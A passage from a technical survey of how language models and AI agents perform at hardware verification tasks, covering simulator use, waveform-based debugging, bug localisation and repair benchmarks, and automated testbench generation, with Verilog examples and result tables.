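The five-step prompt cut crashes to 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 25% for Kimi. Gemini's score returned to its level without tools, but Kimi's remained well below. The additional tools made little further difference, which Yubeaton and colleagues take as evidence that the models' reasoning is the limiting factor. That comparison may be flawed, because their example run for the second version already uses Verilator and Yosys. In any case, neither tool was meant to test the circuit's behaviour.

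Some models also used the simulator much more than others. With the basic harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro used it in 18% of its runs and GLM-4.7 in 97%. GLM-4.7 still had a low score, so running the simulator isn't enough if the model can't use the result. With the five-step prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated in 64% of its correct runs and 41% of its incorrect ones, which suggests that simulation helps, although easy problems may also be easier to simulate.

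### Small models with a lot of help

Shankar, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *David vs. Goliath*, tested whether feedback and planning could make up for a lack of ability. They gave small models a plan, example circuits and up to five rounds of correction. Each round checked for syntax errors and unused connections, then ran functional tests. The table shows CVDP scores for single answers and for the full system:

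| Task | Granite-4 (3 billion parameters) | DeepSeek-R1 (7 billion) | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a module | 9.6% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 17.0% → 24.5% |
| Write from a specification | 6.4% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 30.8% → 18.0% |
| Modify a module | 0% → 1.8% | 0% → 0% | 20.0% → 12.7% |
| Fix a bug | 2.9% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 20.0% → 22.9% |
| Improve a module | 20.5% → 48.8% | 21.3% → 51.3% | 41.0% → 44.7% |

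Two even weaker models, SmolLM2 and Nemotron-Mini, followed the same pattern. Shankar and colleagues say that small models can come close to large ones with enough help, but among the code-writing tasks this was true only of improving modules. Such a task starts from existing code and often involves a tool warning that shows what to fix.

In the module-completion tasks, 84 of DeepSeek-R1's 94 answers had syntax errors at first. With the full system, none did, but all 94 failed the functional tests. The model could use compiler messages to fix syntax but couldn't use failed tests to correct the circuit. Problems with the system itself may explain some of the other results. Granite-4's syntax errors rose from 52 to 84 on the same tasks, perhaps because the system shortened large files to fit the model's limited context.

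### Repairing hardware with little simulation

The April 2026 results from HWE-Bench show little connection between how much agents used their tools and how many bugs they fixed. Cui and colleagues estimated the costs from the developers' published prices:

| Model | Tool calls per task | Cost per task | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78 | $1.81 | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | $0.51 | 68.1% |
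| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | $0.26 | 66.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 40 | $0.54 | 63.1% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 41 | $0.50 | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57 | $0.10 | 52.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 28 | $0.16 | 47.7% |

The two Claude models hardly compiled or simulated anything, yet they came within 3 to 4 points of GPT-5.4, and Sonnet cost about a seventh as much. DeepSeek V3.2 compiled often but solved far fewer tasks. Strong models can evidently repair many hardware bugs by reading the code alone, at least when the problem statement is as clear as those in HWE-Bench.

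Simulation might still have helped the Claude models, because their most common mistakes involved outdated values and handshakes between modules, which show up only when the circuit runs. OriGent offers some evidence that using feedback is itself a skill. Cui and colleagues kept the same harness throughout, so the small Qwen model had its tools from the start, but its score rose sharply only after training.

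### Separating missing feedback from missing skill

The most careful comparison of feedback so far comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AIChipBench*. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 designed circuits that run language models. A mistake in a value that such a circuit stores can leave the current output correct and spoil a later one. The agents debugged their designs with public tests, and hidden tests decided whether each design was acceptable. All attempts at a task had the same limits on time, tool calls and tokens, but the public tests gave different amounts of information:

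| What the public tests reported | Accepted designs, of 384 attempts |
|---|---|
| Wrong outputs only | 144 (38%) |
| Also whether any stored value was wrong | 208 (54%) |
| The first wrong stored value, with its location and the expected value | 295 (77%) |

Each step helped all four agents on all three tasks. Extra attempts can't explain this, because the budgets were equal. The agents also fixed wrong stored values more often when they knew where to look, succeeding in 74% of attempts when the tests gave the location and 51% when the tests reported only that something was wrong. This strongly supports the optimistic view, since the same models did twice as well with better information.

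However, the information was unusually good because it came from an exact reference model that gives the correct stored values at every step. Engineers often don't have such a model for a new circuit. Passing the public tests also didn't prove that a design was correct, since 148 designs in the main part of the benchmark passed all of them and then failed the final grading.

A better experiment would also test whether agents can produce their own feedback. The same model would repair the same clearly described bugs, several times each, under three conditions with equal budgets. In the first, it could read and edit the code but not run it. In the second, it could also simulate the circuit with tests it wrote itself. In the third, it would also get tests written by engineers. Separate hidden tests would be used to grade every repair.

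If scores rose when the model could run its own tests, the main problem would be a lack of tools. If they rose only with the engineers' tests, the model would be weak at turning a description into a useful test. If they stayed low in all three conditions, that would suggest the model lacks skill at repair. The experiment should also try more than one budget, because simulation takes time. In AIChipBench, a 50% larger budget raised acceptance on the longest version of one task from 40% to 59%.

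## Finding bugs in simulation waveforms

An error log shows which output was wrong and when, but the error often starts inside the circuit several cycles earlier. Engineers look for the cause in the waveform, which also records internal signals. Language models read waveforms poorly as plain text and much better when they can use search tools. A model that finds a bug this way still can't always fix it.

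### Tracing an error back to its cause

Suppose a circuit adds up numbers in groups. A number `x` arrives at every clock edge, and `last` is high for the final number of each group. At that edge, the circuit should output the group's total and clear its running sum:

```
module group_sum (input clk, input last, input [7:0] x,
                  output reg [7:0] total);
  reg [7:0] sum;
  initial begin sum = 0; total = 0; end
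  always @(posedge clk) begin
    if (last) begin
      total <= sum + x;
      sum <= 0;
    end
    sum <= sum + x;
  end
endmodule
```

A test sends 1, 2, 3 as one group and 4, 1, 2 as the next. The first total is 6, which is right, but the second is 13 instead of 7. The waveform shows these values after each edge:

| Edge | `x` | `last` | `sum` | Correct `sum` | `total` | Correct `total` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
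| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 0 | 13 | 7 |

The engineer starts with the first wrong output, the 13 at edge 6. The circuit computed it from `last`, `x` and the value of `sum` before the edge. The values of `last` and `x` were right, but `sum` was 11 instead of 5. The 11 came from adding 1 to 10 at edge 5, and the 10 came from adding 4 to 6 at edge 4. Both times `x` was right and the old `sum` was already wrong.

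At edge 3, `sum` became 6 when it should have become 0. This time all the values that fed it were right, with `sum` at 3, `x` at 3 and `last` high, so the mistake must be in the logic that updates `sum`. It took effect three cycles before the wrong total appeared. The code does clear `sum`, but the line after the `if` assigns it again at the same edge, and in Verilog the later assignment overrides the earlier one. Moving that line above the `if` fixes the circuit.

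The rule is to step back until you reach a wrong value whose inputs are all correct. Applying it requires knowing what `sum` should be at each edge. The test checks only `total`, so the engineer has to fill in the "Correct `sum`" column from the specification. This is easy for one running sum but much harder for a processor with thousands of internal signals.

### How a VCD file stores values

Here is part of the VCD file for this test, with times in nanoseconds and a rising clock edge every 10 ns:

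```
$var wire 1 ! clk $end
$var wire 1 " last $end
$var wire 8 % x $end
$var reg 8 & sum $end
$var reg 8 ' total $end
...
#30
1!
b110 &
b110 '
#35
0!
0"
b100 %
#40
1!
b1010 &
#45
0!
b1 %
#50
1!
b1011 &
#55
0!
1"
b10 %
#60
1!
b1101 &
b1101 '
```

The first lines give each signal a short code. After that, a line such as `#30` gives a time, and the lines below it list only the signals that changed at that time. `b110 &` means that `sum` became binary 110, or 6.

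To find `total` at 55 ns, a reader has to go back through the file to the last line that ends in `'`, which is at 30 ns. At the 60 ns clock edge, the file lists the new value of `sum`, 13, but the circuit computed `total` from the old value, the 11 listed at 50 ns. Anyone who mixes up the old and new values will be a cycle off at every step of the search.

Real VCD files can also be too large for any current model to take in. *Back to the Future* (Yang, Lobov and Karpati, 2026) reports that they routinely exceed 10 GB for a large block of a chip.

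### WaveformQA: reading a waveform as text

WaveformQA, which Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, has 360 questions about simulations of five open-source RISC-V processors. The eight categories cover looking up values, counting changes, calculating times, ordering events, following several steps, finding moments when several signals match, ignoring misleading details, and following state machines. For example, a question might be about the value of an address eight cycles after an interrupt. A program computes the correct answers from the simulation recordings.

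The models received a section of the recording as text, along with one question. They had no tools.

| Model | Context limit (tokens) | Correct, of all 360 | Recording too long | Correct, of those that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 million | 64.7% | 20.0% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 million | 57.8% | 26.7% | 79% |
| Qwen3 30B | 256,000 | 18.9% | 73.3% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 200,000 | 14.7% | 80.0% | 74% |

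Most of the difference in total scores comes from how much text each model can take in. Sonnet 4.6 scored 50 points higher than Sonnet 4.5 overall, but only 11 points higher on the questions that fit within both models' limits.

Longer recordings also caused more mistakes even when they fit within the context limit. As recordings grew from 5,000 to 30,000 value changes, Gemini's accuracy fell from 86% to 78% and Sonnet 4.6's from 82% to 74%. The number of signals had no consistent effect on accuracy, although recordings with more signals reach the context limit sooner.

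All these scores are for recordings converted from VCD to JSON. On the questions that fit, Gemini's error rate was 67.9% with VCD and 21.2% with JSON, even though VCD is more compact. Liu and colleagues suggest that models have seen more JSON in training, and that full signal names are easier to follow than codes such as `!`. The JSON version also lists all the changes to one signal together, so the model has less to reconstruct. Since simulators normally produce VCD, the scores in the table probably overstate how well a model would do with an unconverted file.

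The four models did worst on questions that ask in what order several signals next change, together getting about 95% of them wrong. That figure rests on only about 30 answers, because each model had 15 such questions and many were too long. Flaws in the questions may also partly explain the result, since it would be surprising if models that answer around 80% of questions correctly overall had almost no ability to put events in order. Registers that share a clock change at the same moment, so if two of the listed signals were tied, a grader that expected one particular order would reject a reasonable answer.

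### When the agent can write a parser

The text-only result looks like good evidence that hardware is different, since few software tasks require reading a million tokens of changing values. But a coding agent wouldn't need to read them. It could write a few lines of Python:

```
value = {}
for line in open("trace.vcd"):
    if line.startswith("#"):
        if int(line[1:]) >= 60:
            break
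    elif line[0] in "01xz":
        value[line[1:].strip()] = line[0]
    elif line[0] == "b":
        bits, code = line[1:].split()
        value[code] = bits
print(value["&"])
```

This reads the file, keeping each signal's latest value, and stops just before 60 ns. It prints 1011, binary for 11, which is the value `sum` held before edge 6. The length of the file hardly matters, because the model receives only the answer. Liu and colleagues generated their correct answers with a program, so an agent could in principle answer all 360 questions the same way. They list tool use as future work. So far, WaveformQA measures how well models read waveforms without tools, which is a poor guide to how well an agent with tools would debug from them.

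Yang and colleagues come close to such an experiment. They load the waveform into a database with one table of signals and another of timed changes, and agents query it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system answered 143 of 150 questions correctly (95.33%). It got 95% of value lookups right and made no mistakes in counting changes or finding when a signal first reached a value. The same model scored 57.8% on WaveformQA. The comparison is loose because the questions differ, and none of Yang and colleagues' question types covers the order of events.

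Yang and colleagues conclude that access to waveform data limits agents more than model ability does. That seems right for looking things up, but most of their questions name the signal to examine, and some also give the time. An engineer who sees a wrong total has to work out, without being told, that `sum` is the next signal to examine.

The database also omits the clock and every signal that never changed, which cut its size by 72%. This could hide a bug, because a signal stuck at 0 may be what the engineer is looking for.

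Agents can also use ready-made tools instead of writing a parser each time. One such tool is wavepeek, a command-line program that returns short answers to queries about waveform files. Du and colleagues found that when agents had no waveform tools, some of the scripts they wrote ran without errors but returned wrong values, which then misled the agents during repair.

### ChipBench: repairs with and without the waveform

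ChipBench tests whether a waveform helps a model fix a bug. Yu and colleagues gave the model each of the 89 repair tasks in two versions, one with the module's description and the faulty code, and one that also included the VCD file.

With the VCD file, 8 models improved and 13 got worse. Yu and colleagues conclude that most current models can't interpret waveforms effectively. That fits Gemini's error rate with VCD in WaveformQA, but the split is weak evidence. If the file made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 38% of the time. The count is also hard to interpret because the detailed results cover only 13 models, not 21. The safest conclusion is that pasting a VCD file into the prompt doesn't reliably help.

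The results by type of bug, for a single attempt, were:

| Bug | Cases | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as multiplying instead of adding | 24 | 58% | 46% | 50% | 38% |
| Assignment of a wrong constant | 30 | 53% | 40% | 43% | 37% |
| Timing, such as a value set in the wrong cycle | 29 | 45% | 45% | 31% | 28% |
| State machine, such as a wrong transition | 6 | 33% | 0% | 50% | 17% |

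(The numbers of cases follow from the published percentages.)

Timing bugs were harder than arithmetic bugs for three of these four models and about equally hard for GPT-5.2. A model can often spot a wrong operator by comparing the code with the description, but to find a value that arrives a cycle late, it has to work out what happens at each clock edge. The state-machine row is weak evidence, since one more success would raise a score by 17 points.

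Some of the other scores are as odd as those for ChipBench's module-writing tasks, probably for the same reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 3 of the 89 modules and Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired 1, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired 35.

### Letting the agent choose what to examine

Engineers usually look at a few signals over a short period of a waveform, form a guess, and then look somewhere else. *VeriTrace* (Liu and Yu, 2026) presents an agent system that works this way.

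VeriTrace writes a module and simulates it. If the test fails, an "inspector" agent selects signals and a time period, and receives a short description of the signals' values over that period. After up to five rounds, the inspector reports the suspected cause of the failure, and a second agent edits the code. VeriTrace keeps only edits that reduce the number of wrong outputs.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, VeriTrace solved all 156 VerilogEval problems in each of three runs. Without the inspector, it scored 98.29%, or 8 failures in 468 attempts. Seven of those failures were on three state machine problems. A state machine's current state depends on a long history of inputs, so looking at earlier cycles should help most on these problems. On one of the three, the inspector also cut token use from about 620,000 to 110,000. Without it, the editing agent made several failed attempts and then rewrote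 the whole module.

Three problems are a small basis for a general conclusion. The conditions were also favourable, because the modules were short and VeriTrace could use the benchmark's own testbench to find when the first error occurred. Liu and Yu leave open whether the method would work on industrial designs, which have incomplete specifications and far more signals.

Du and colleagues tried waveform tools on much larger designs, the chip projects in HWE-Bench. As the section on error logs described, their framework first makes its own failing test from the bug report. The agent can then search the waveform with five kinds of query. It can look up signals by name, find when the behaviour first goes wrong, list the logic that drives a signal, see which of that logic was active in the failing run, and translate raw numbers into meaningful names such as the states of a state machine. Du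 and colleagues ran 388 tasks with each of three models:

| Model | Usual agent | With the framework |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 273 (70%) | 312 (80%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 258 (66%) | 303 (78%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 243 (63%) | 297 (77%) |

The waveform tools account for only part of this gain. The framework also searches for other code that the same fix should change, and replays the failing test after each repair. The search uses the design as the tools build it, because the source can be misleading. For example, one module in the CVA6 processor appears in one place in the source but 60 times in the finished design.

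Du and colleagues reran DeepSeek V4 Flash with parts of the framework removed. It solved fewer tasks without the waveform tools and the check that the test reproduces the reported bug. Removing the search for related code and the replay caused a larger drop. On Rocket Chip, removing the waveform part did not reduce the number solved. In large projects, making a fix complete therefore seems to matter more than seeing the failure more clearly.

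Usable waveforms also weren't available for every bug. DeepSeek V4 Flash failed 115 tasks without the framework. For 39 of these, Du and colleagues couldn't get a waveform from the project's simulation, and for another 11 the waveform didn't show the failure properly. That leaves 65 where waveform evidence could have helped. Some of the remaining failures happened because the model didn't know a rule of the design, as with the wrongly ordered key-manager data in OpenTitan.

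### Knowing what the internal values should be

An agent that can query any signal can get the `sum` column of the table above, but not the "Correct `sum`" column. AIChipBench showed how useful the correct values are, since agents did twice as well when the tests gave them the first wrong stored value and what it should have been.

*VeriPilot* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gets the correct values from a reference model written in Python. It runs the circuit and the reference model on the same inputs until their outputs differ. It then pairs Python variables with circuit signals based on their names, how their values change and how they connect to other variables. In the group-sum example, a Python variable holding the running total would be paired with `sum`, and comparing the two after every edge would show that they first differ at edge 3. VeriPilot traces back from the wrong output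 until it reaches signals that agree with the reference, then gives the language model the circuit code in between and the matching Python.

On CVDP's bug-fixing tasks, VeriPilot raised GPT-4o's success rate from 54.3% to 85.71%. The percentages imply an increase from 19 to 30 repairs out of 35 tasks. MAGE, an agent system that also simulates its code and tries again, reached 65.71% with the same model, so repeated attempts alone are unlikely to explain the gain. Wang and colleagues translated the tasks into plain Verilog and removed hints about the fix, so the scores aren't comparable with other CVDP results.

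They also tested what each kind of information contributed:

| What the model received | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and wrong outputs | 57% | 74% |
| Also the location of the bug | 69% | 83% |
| Also the reference code, without the location | 80% | 89% |
| Both location and reference code | 86% | 91% |

(GPT-4o's starting score here is one task higher than the 54.3% in the paper's summary.)

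The reference code helped more than the location did, which makes sense because the Python code contains a correct version of the algorithm and an AI model can translate the relevant part into Verilog. A company that already has a detailed reference model could benefit in the same way. Other companies would need someone to write one, and ChipBench found that AI models are bad at this for complex modules.

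A correct reference model can also fail to help locate a bug. In one task, the circuit counts in decimal and stores each digit in its own register, while the Python model stores one binary number and converts it for display. The outputs should agree, but most of the circuit's internal signals have no counterpart in the model. Pairing signals with variables in the model is unreliable even in less extreme cases. On the 16 tasks that GPT-4o couldn't solve alone, about one in five of VeriPilot's pairs was wrong.

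*RTLDetective* (Javidnia, Zhang and Koushanfar, 2026) uses a small language model to predict the correct internal values from the specification, so it doesn't need a reference model. It then reruns the simulation and forces signals to the predicted values for a few cycles. If the failing check now passes and no earlier check fails, it accepts the prediction.

In the group-sum example, forcing `sum` to 0 after edge 3 makes the second total 7, so the check passes. But forcing it to 5 just before edge 6 also makes the check pass, so a passing check alone doesn't identify the cause. RTLDetective therefore applies the engineer's rule and looks for a signal that differs from its predicted value while the signals feeding it match theirs.

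RTLDetective repaired 86.1% of 194 bugs, compared with 72.2% for MEIC, the best earlier system in the comparison, when both used the same 30-billion-parameter model. Most of that lead did not come from waveform debugging, because 22 of the 27 additional bugs it fixed were syntax errors, which prevent the simulation from running. Javidnia and colleagues report that searching for wrong values raised the success rate on the 81 non-syntax bugs by 7.4 points, or about 6 bugs. The search is promising because it needs only a specification and a failing test, but the evidence for it is still limited.

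### VeriBugBench: realistic bugs with known locations

Researchers need many bugs with known locations to measure whether a system finds the right line. Real bug fixes often change several places, and bugs invented by hand may not resemble the mistakes engineers make. *VeriBugBench* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) creates new bugs by reversing typical fixes.

They began with 1,298 commits related to bug fixes in 300 Verilog projects and identified the most common kinds of change. If engineers often repair a circuit by adding a missing nonblocking assignment, then deleting one from a correct circuit should produce a realistic bug. They defined 19 such operations, including one that moves a nonblocking assignment to a different place, which could have caused the bug in the group-sum circuit.

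A bug is useful for debugging experiments only if a test exposes it. Many of the projects' own tests were weak, so GPT-4 wrote additional inputs for each project. The original test for one memory wrote to and read from address 0 a hundred times. The new inputs covered other addresses, simultaneous reads and writes, and reads while the memory was disabled. With these inputs, 31 of the memory's 86 bugs changed its outputs, up from 22.

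Across 45 projects, Meng and colleagues found 167,750 places where one of the operations could apply. They created 7,358 faulty versions and kept the 2,608 that ran and gave different outputs from the correct design. Each comes with the correct code, a test that triggers the bug, and the file and line of the change.

This selection favours bugs that are easy to expose, since nearly two thirds of the candidates failed to qualify even with the extra inputs. Every bug also consists of a single change, while the median fix in Phoenix-bench touches three files. The set contains few bugs in declarations, though declarations make up about a quarter of the changes in the real fixes. Meng and colleagues evaluated the benchmark but did not test any debugging system on it, so it is still unclear how well current models would do.

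### Why finding and fixing need separate scores

Most benchmarks score only whether the final patch passes the tests. A patch can pass without dealing with the cause. Someone who noticed that the second total in the group-sum example was too high by exactly the first total might change one line:

```
total <= sum + x - total;
```

This gives 6 and then 7, so the test passes. The circuit still never clears `sum`, so the third total will be wrong. This change counts as a success under a repair score but would not under a score for finding the bug.

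A model can also fail to fix a bug that has been correctly located. In one of the CVDP tasks, VeriPilot narrowed the search in a 32-bit adder from 131 lines to 19, but GPT-4o couldn't write a correct fix. GPT-5 could, with largely the same evidence. VeriPilot also found the faulty logic in a multiplier, but the repair needed new modules and pipeline stages, and neither model managed it. *FVDebug* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a system that explains failures found by formal verification. The system scored 95.6% for the quality of its explanations on 38 real failures, while its first proposed fix worked for 71.1% of them. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them is only a rough guide.

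An older paper, *Location is Key* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), scored the two skills separately, using small modules with 102 bugs, mostly single wrong operators, numbers or names. Its specially trained model identified the faulty line 93.3% of the time, compared with 90.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 77.9% for GPT-4. Giving that model's answers to GPT-3.5 raised GPT-3.5's repair rate from 40.39% to 58.92%, which still left about two bugs in five unfixed. On Phoenix-bench, by contrast, a list of the right files hardly helped, which suggests that a location has to be quite precise to be useful.

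Scores for finding bugs also have problems. Yao and colleagues counted GPT-4 and Claude as correct if the faulty line appeared anywhere in the response, even among several others. VeriPilot's search area for a coffee-machine controller covered 157 of 222 lines, which hardly narrows the search. A fair score has to account for how much code the system points to and accept more than one answer where that makes sense. In the group-sum circuit, an engineer could reasonably blame either the line that clears `sum` or the line that overrides it.

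A separate score would also show when a failed repair is still useful, because an engineer who gets the right 19 lines along with a bad patch has much less left to do than one who gets only the bad patch.

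## Generating testbenches that catch bugs

Nearly every debugging method in the previous section starts from a failing test, which someone has to write first. *FIXME* (Wan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) repeats a 2015 Synopsys estimate that debugging takes 36% of verification time, while building testbenches, writing test cases and improving coverage together take 56%.

AI agents can now write complete testbenches that compile and run. Most published evaluations measure how much of the design these testbenches exercise. Only a few measure whether the testbenches catch bugs, and those results are much worse.

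### The parts of a testbench

Suppose the design under test is a queue that holds up to four numbers and returns them in the order they arrived. Engineers call this a FIFO, for "first in, first out". A full testbench for it has seven parts:

- The stimulus is a list of operations, such as "write 5, write 7, read".
- The driver turns each operation into signals. To write 5, it puts 5 on the data input and raises the write signal for one clock cycle.
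- The monitor watches the pins and translates them back into operations, such as "a read returned 5".
- The reference model gets the same operations and predicts the results. For a FIFO, an ordinary software queue is enough.
- The scoreboard compares the predictions with what the monitor saw and reports any difference.
- Coverage records what the tests exercised. The simulator measures code coverage by itself, for example which lines ran and which signals changed. For functional coverage, somebody has to list the scenarios that matter, such as a write to a full queue.
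- Assertions state rules that must hold throughout the simulation, for example that the queue is never full and empty at once.

UVM, the Universal Verification Methodology, is the standard SystemVerilog class library for building these parts. It specifies what each part does and how the parts communicate, so a team that has a driver for one kind of bus can reuse it for every design with that bus. But UVM requires a lot of code. A UVM testbench typically grows to four or five times the size of the design, according to *From Concept to Practice* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

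Much UVM code has little to do with the circuit being tested. In *An Agentic Python Framework for LLM-Driven UVM Testbench Synthesis*, Kumar (2026) sorted the errors from 312 attempts by language models to generate UVM code. About 58% of the errors involved tasks specific to UVM, such as registering a component, connecting two components or creating them in the right order.

### Four tests for a testbench

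A generated testbench should compile, accept a correct design, exercise most of the design, and reject faulty versions of it. A testbench can easily meet the first three criteria without being useful. An empty testbench compiles and accepts every design, and one that sends many inputs but never checks an output can reach full code coverage.

To check the last point, researchers make mutants, which are copies of a correct design with one deliberate bug each, and count how many the testbench rejects. A very small example shows why this tells them something that coverage doesn't. The correct design is a single OR gate, `y = a | b`, and the mutant replaces it with an AND gate. The test applies the inputs 00, 11 and 00:

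| `a` | `b` | Correct output (OR) | Mutant's output (AND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only line of code runs, and every signal goes from 0 to 1 and back, so line and toggle coverage are both 100%. The mutant's outputs match the original's throughout this test, so even a perfect scoreboard would accept it. The input 01 exposes the mutant, because OR gives 1 and AND gives 0.

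Condition coverage, a stricter measure, would have revealed the gap, since it checks whether each input has decided the result on its own. But it can miss bugs too. Suppose a network filter accepts packets whose type field equals hexadecimal 0800, and a mutant ignores the last bit of the field. Tests with types 0800 and 1234 make the comparison both true and false, which is enough for full coverage. Only a packet of type 0801 distinguishes the mutant from the correct design. This example comes from a task in DVBench, a benchmark described below.

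Some mutants can't be caught because they behave exactly like the original design. In a 4-bit counter, for example, changing `q == 15` to `q >= 15` has no effect because 15 is the highest value. Counting such mutants as misses would understate how well the testbench works. *GateTruth* (2026) describes a tool called MCY that uses formal equivalence checking to remove them before scoring.

Mutants also don't help if the reference model shares a mistake with the design. Suppose a circuit should output the average of two 8-bit numbers, rounded down:

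```
// the design
assign avg = (a + b) >> 1;

// the reference model
function bit [7:0] expected(bit [7:0] a, bit [7:0] b);
  return (a + b) >> 1;
endfunction
```

The average of 200 and 100 is 150. But all the values are eight bits wide, so Verilog keeps only the low eight bits of the sum. The sum, 300, becomes 44, and half of that is 22. The design and the reference model both produce 22, so the scoreboard reports no error. More tests wouldn't help, because the two produce the same output for every input.

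A model that writes the testbench by reading the RTL can easily copy a mistake like this. Writing the reference model in another language offers some protection, because Python or C would give 150 for the same formula. Companies usually prefer C or C++ for reference models, mainly because these languages connect easily to SystemVerilog (*UVLLM* (2024)).

### CVDP: low scores for testbench writing

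The CVDP benchmark, by Pinckney and colleagues, divides testbench work into three tasks, each starting from a test plan. In a stimulus task, the model writes the inputs but no checks. In a checker task, it writes code that checks whether the outputs are right. In an assertion task, it adds assertions to an existing testbench.

Pinckney and colleagues only outline the hidden grading scripts for these tasks and don't mention mutants. They list "insufficient coverage" among the reasons for failure, and the scripts presumably grade stimulus answers on coverage, since those answers contain no checks.

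The scores from June 2025 were well below those for writing circuits:

| Task | Problems | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write stimulus | 68 | 25% | 16% | 21% |
| Write a checker | 53 | 6% | 10% | 5% |
| Write assertions | 68 | 19% | 12% | 13% |
| For comparison: write a module from a specification | 78 | 48% | 44% | 31% |

On the harder problems meant for agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7% on stimulus and 0% on checkers.

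Many answers weren't even valid SystemVerilog. The reason may be a shortage of example testbenches. When Wan and colleagues collected public hardware designs, they found over a million modules but only about 7,000 with a testbench. Pinckney and colleagues suggest instead that the errors occur because testbench code is more procedural than circuit descriptions. That seems less likely, since language models are best at procedural code.

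The 6% for Claude may also be too low. In a separate run on all 101 checker problems, before unclear ones were filtered out, it passed 23% with one attempt at each. Filtering hardly changed its average on this task, so it doesn't explain the 17-point difference, which is also too large to be chance. Even 23% is less than half Claude's score for writing modules.

### FIXME: separate tests for each step

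FIXME has 747 tasks in five areas: 149 on understanding specifications, 111 on writing reference models, 158 on testbenches, 61 on assertions and 268 on debugging. The designs are small, with modules of 200 lines or more counted as "large".

Wan and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, with five attempts per task. On average, 66% of the answers had correct syntax and 38% worked. No model passed half of the tasks in any area except understanding specifications. Every generated testbench covered less than half of the lines and less than half of the signal changes.

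The researchers graded testbenches on syntax, function and coverage, but did not use mutants. They also graded the AI-written reference models twice, once with the projects' original testbenches and once with versions that engineers had improved. The original testbenches missed roughly 30% of the errors.

The five areas are independent, so misunderstanding the specification does not affect the testbench task. VerifLLMBench is narrower still. According to *DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026), models write single UVM components, which are then put into a ready-made testbench. Tests like these can show which step is hard, but in a real project one engineer's misreading of the specification can end up in the test plan, the reference model and the scoreboard.

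### Systems that raise coverage

#### UVM²: refining the stimulus

UVM², the system that Ye and colleagues built on DeepSeek-V3, starts by listing the functions in the specification and planning a test for each. Templates supply three UVM components that look nearly the same in every testbench. The model writes the others, including the driver, monitor and scoreboard, and has up to two rounds to repair the code if the simulation reports errors.

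UVM² then reads the coverage report, sorts the gaps by type and prompts the model for new stimulus aimed at them. If the report for the FIFO showed that the queue had never been full, the model might add a test that writes five numbers without reading any. If the new stimulus breaks the testbench, UVM² goes back to the last working version. This refinement step added 7.6 percentage points of code coverage and 9.7 of functional coverage.

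On nine designs of about 400 to 1,600 lines, it reached 87.44% code coverage and 89.58% functional coverage on average. It took 1.7 hours per design, compared with 27 hours for experienced engineers. The engineers still had to define the scenarios that functional coverage counts.

#### HAVEN: no raw UVM

*HAVEN* (Meng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has the model write almost no UVM code. The model, GPT-5.2, reads the specification and fills in a structured form with the signals, their widths and the type of bus. A program inserts these details into templates that already contain correct bus timing.

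The model doesn't write the stimulus in SystemVerilog either. It chooses from ten kinds of step and supplies the values. To send a byte through a serial port and wait until the port has finished, it might write:

```
{ "type": "register_write", "addr": "0x10", "value": "0x5A" }
{ "type": "poll", "addr": "0x14", "condition": "done = 1",
  "timeout": 1000 }
```

The program turns each step into UVM code. The timeout is there because models often write loops that wait forever.

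The 19 testbenches were for designs of 180 to 11,154 lines and cost an average of 37 cents each. All of them compiled, but when the researchers removed the templates for three of the designs, none of those three testbenches did. Most of the code coverage also came from the templates and fixed rules, which reached 84.6% before the model had written any stimulus. Three rounds of stimulus from the model raised this to 90.6%. The gain was largest for a memory controller, from 41.6% to 89.2%, because the controller needs a start-up sequence that the fixed rules don't include.

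On nine designs that HAVEN shares with UVM², HAVEN averaged 91.0% code coverage and 90.7% functional coverage, which is 3.6 and 1.1 points above UVM². The comparison is weak because HAVEN copied the UVM² figures from the earlier paper and used GPT-5.2, a much newer model than UVM²'s DeepSeek-V3. HAVEN also defines its own list of scenarios for functional coverage, while engineers defined the list for UVM².

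The two papers don't seem to use the same nine designs. The memory controller called SDRAM has 604 lines in one paper and 3,929 in the other, and UVM² has a SHA-256 circuit where HAVEN has one for SHA-3, a different algorithm.

A bigger problem is that it is unclear how many wrong outputs HAVEN's testbenches would catch. They use the same scoreboard template for an encryption circuit, a timer and an Ethernet controller, and one template can't contain the right answers for all three. Running the testbenches on mutants, which are copies of a design with bugs inserted on purpose, would have measured how many they catch.

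#### UVMarvel: subsystems

UVMarvel generates testbenches for groups of connected blocks. Ye, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested it in *UVmarvel* on six industrial subsystems of roughly 800 to more than 3,000 lines, where its testbenches averaged 95.65% code coverage. The earlier UVM² couldn't produce a working testbench for any of them.

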